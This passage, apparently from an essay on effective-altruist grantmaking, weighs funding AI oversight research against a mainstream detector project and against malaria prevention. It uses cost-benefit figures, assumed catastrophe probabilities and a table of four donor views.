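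Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion per basis point, about 13 times the price at which Sempere would reject a project. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Shulman and Thornley ask whether a measure is worth more than it costs, while Sempere asks whether a donor with a limited budget could buy the same reduction in risk for less. He compares this to buying headphones. He would have paid $6,000 or more if he had to, but excellent ones cost less than $500.

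Mainstream research can easily pass the first test and still fail the second, so this difference matters a great deal for diffusion. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley call the $20 million for NSF's safety programme a promising step. Suppose that *p* is 10%, that frontier-risk research is as effective as in the example, and that a catastrophe has Shulman and Thornley's discounted value. The NSF programme would then repay its cost at a transfer rate of only about 0.016, without counting any benefit from better robots or safer cars. At that rate, a private donor who could have funded oversight instead would have lost more than 98% of the possible reduction in risk.

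A government that follows cost-benefit analysis should fund both $10 million grants if the benefits of each exceed its cost. The detector meets that test because its ordinary benefit alone is $30 million, and oversight meets it whenever *p* is above 0.1%. It makes sense to argue about diffusion only when the budget is fixed.

### Four kinds of donor

The table applies the example's values to donors with a fixed budget. It uses a *p* of 0.1% for low risk and 10% for high risk, and a transfer rate of 0.2 for low transfer and 0.9 for high transfer.

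| Donor's view | Value of oversight | Value of detector | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, low transfer | $10 million | $32 million | Fund the detector only if it beats the best causes outside AI |
| Low risk, high transfer | $10 million | $39 million | The same; if the money must stay in AI, prefer mainstream research |
| High risk, low transfer | $1,000 million | $230 million | Keep the money in frontier-risk research |
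| High risk, high transfer | $1,000 million | $930 million | Prefer frontier-risk research slightly, and accept mainstream projects that are cheaper or bring in other money |

The first two policies mention causes outside AI because an optimist who can spend the money on anything has better options than either grant. Sempere puts the cheapest way to save a life at about $5,000, so $10 million spent on something like malaria prevention would save about 2,000 people. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the oversight grant saves 80 people on average. It would save more than malaria prevention only if *p* were above 2.5%. The detector's $30 million benefit is worth about four lives at $7 million each, and at a transfer rate of 0.2 its effect on catastrophic risk adds another 16. (Oversight now does more good than the detector because this calculation counts everyone in the world, which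 makes *L* 56 times larger.)

An optimist can therefore oppose diffusion and want the fund, with its donors' permission, to give its money to a better cause outside AI. On these numbers, the detector is the best of the three choices only if its transfer rate is very close to 1 or higher.

Other optimists may want the money to stay where it is. The tournament's participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce existential risk. Hadshar reports that AI got the largest share of both, even from superforecasters, who thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They may have thought that AI risk was more neglected. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk when they were asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet.

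A pessimist can accept diffusion too. In the last row of the table, moving the whole grant to the detector loses only 7% of the grant's value. A partner who added a tenth more money to the mainstream project would offset that loss, as would a one-year hiring delay at the oversight team. When a medical budget pays for the detector, the pessimist loses nothing, even at a low transfer rate. A pessimist who is sure that no affordable research can prevent the catastrophe can still fund the detector for its benefit to patients.
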